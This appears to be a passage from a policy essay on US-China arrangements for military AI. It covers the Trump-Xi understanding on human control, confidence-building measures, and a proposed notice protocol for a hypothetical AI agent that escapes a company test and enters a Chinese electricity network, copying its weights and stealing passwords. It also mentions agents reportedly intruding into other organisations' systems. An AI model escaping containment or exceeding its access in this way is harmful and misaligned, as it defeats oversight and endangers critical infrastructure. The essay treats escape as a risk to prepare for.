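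The main result came out the next day, when Bessent said in a CNBC television interview that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

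The understanding, as Bessent worded it, forbids very little, because hardly any army would launch a major operation without human involvement. It would not stop a commander from ordering an attack and letting autonomous drones choose the targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

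### Confidence-building, not arms control

Erica Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that it is a mistake to judge the September agreement as arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no verification or enforcement. She classes them, like the hotline and the Helsinki notices, as confidence-building measures, which make rivals more transparent to each other. Limits on AI would be hard to verify, and she also expects governments to be reluctant to accept them because AI's military advantages are uncertain. But neither country wants an accidental war, and that shared interest is enough for confidence-building measures.

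She makes only modest claims for it. A government can easily abandon a voluntary measure, as Russia did in 2023, and such measures are unlikely to deter a government that means to attack. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself and distract officials from the practical security benefits. She also thinks some distinctive features of AI limit how far the Cold War examples apply.

This seems the right way to judge the agreement, although her category covers very different things. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set binding limits on what captains could do, and it has the best record of the Cold War measures discussed here. The September agreement so far resembles the hotline, which gave leaders a way to talk and let them decide what to discuss. If officials want something closer to the naval agreement, they will need a few specific rules and a regular meeting where specialists review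 the year's complaints. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing should form a habit of talking before they need it.

China's record with military channels is a reason for caution. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Soviet and American admirals mostly kept meeting when relations were bad, whereas China has treated contact as a favour it can withdraw.

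The two militaries are now on better terms. They held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and met in Shanghai later that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). The AI dialogue, however, began inside the trade talks, and a warning channel should not depend on the state of a trade dispute. On 16 November the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

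### A notice about an escaped agent

Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, raises the possibility that AI agents could get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems this year. He sees no clear way for one government to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and reaches the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The table lists what a useful notice to Beijing would contain.

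| Content of the notice | Use to China | What the United States or the company would fear |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped, and who is responsible for it | Suggests an accident and gives officials someone to call | Admitting fault, and facing claims for damages |
| The network addresses, accounts and files it uses | Lets engineers find it and block it | Revealing the company's systems and the software flaws the agent exploited |
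| The task it was given, its tools and any passwords it has stolen | Helps predict what it will do next | Showing what the model can do and how the company tests it |
| Whether it has copied its own weights | Tells engineers whether cutting its connection would stop it | Telling a rival where to find a valuable model |
| What the company has done so far, and when the next message will come | Keeps the two responses from interfering with each other | Promising control that it does not have |

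China would have its own fears. Confirming that the agent had got in would reveal a weakness in its electricity network, and describing how its engineers had noticed would help the next intruder hide. China might also suspect that the "accident" was a cover story for spies who had been caught.

The details that are most awkward to disclose are also the most convincing. For example, Chinese officials might at first think an attack and an accident equally likely. They would learn little from a bare denial, because almost any government would send one. A deliberate attacker would be less likely to send a full technical notice, because it would help the victim throw the attacker out. If an attacker would send such a notice a tenth of the time, and a government that had suffered an accident would send one half the time, then receiving it would lower the chance of an attack from 50 to about 17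 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the chance rises to about 64 per cent if no full notice comes. A channel can therefore make an innocent government look guilty if that government is slow to give notice, which may happen because the company does not yet know that its agent is missing or has not told anyone.

Splitting the notice in two would help. A short first message, due within hours, would give the time of the escape, the affected addresses and a contact, with no admission of fault. A second message could describe the software flaws and the model once engineers on both sides had begun to contain the agent, and the company could leave out whatever the Chinese engineers did not need. Both governments would have to agree on the form beforehand and require their own companies to report escapes quickly. They should also send practice notices to the engineers who defend the networks, because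 in 1995 Norway's warning reached Russia but not the radar operators.
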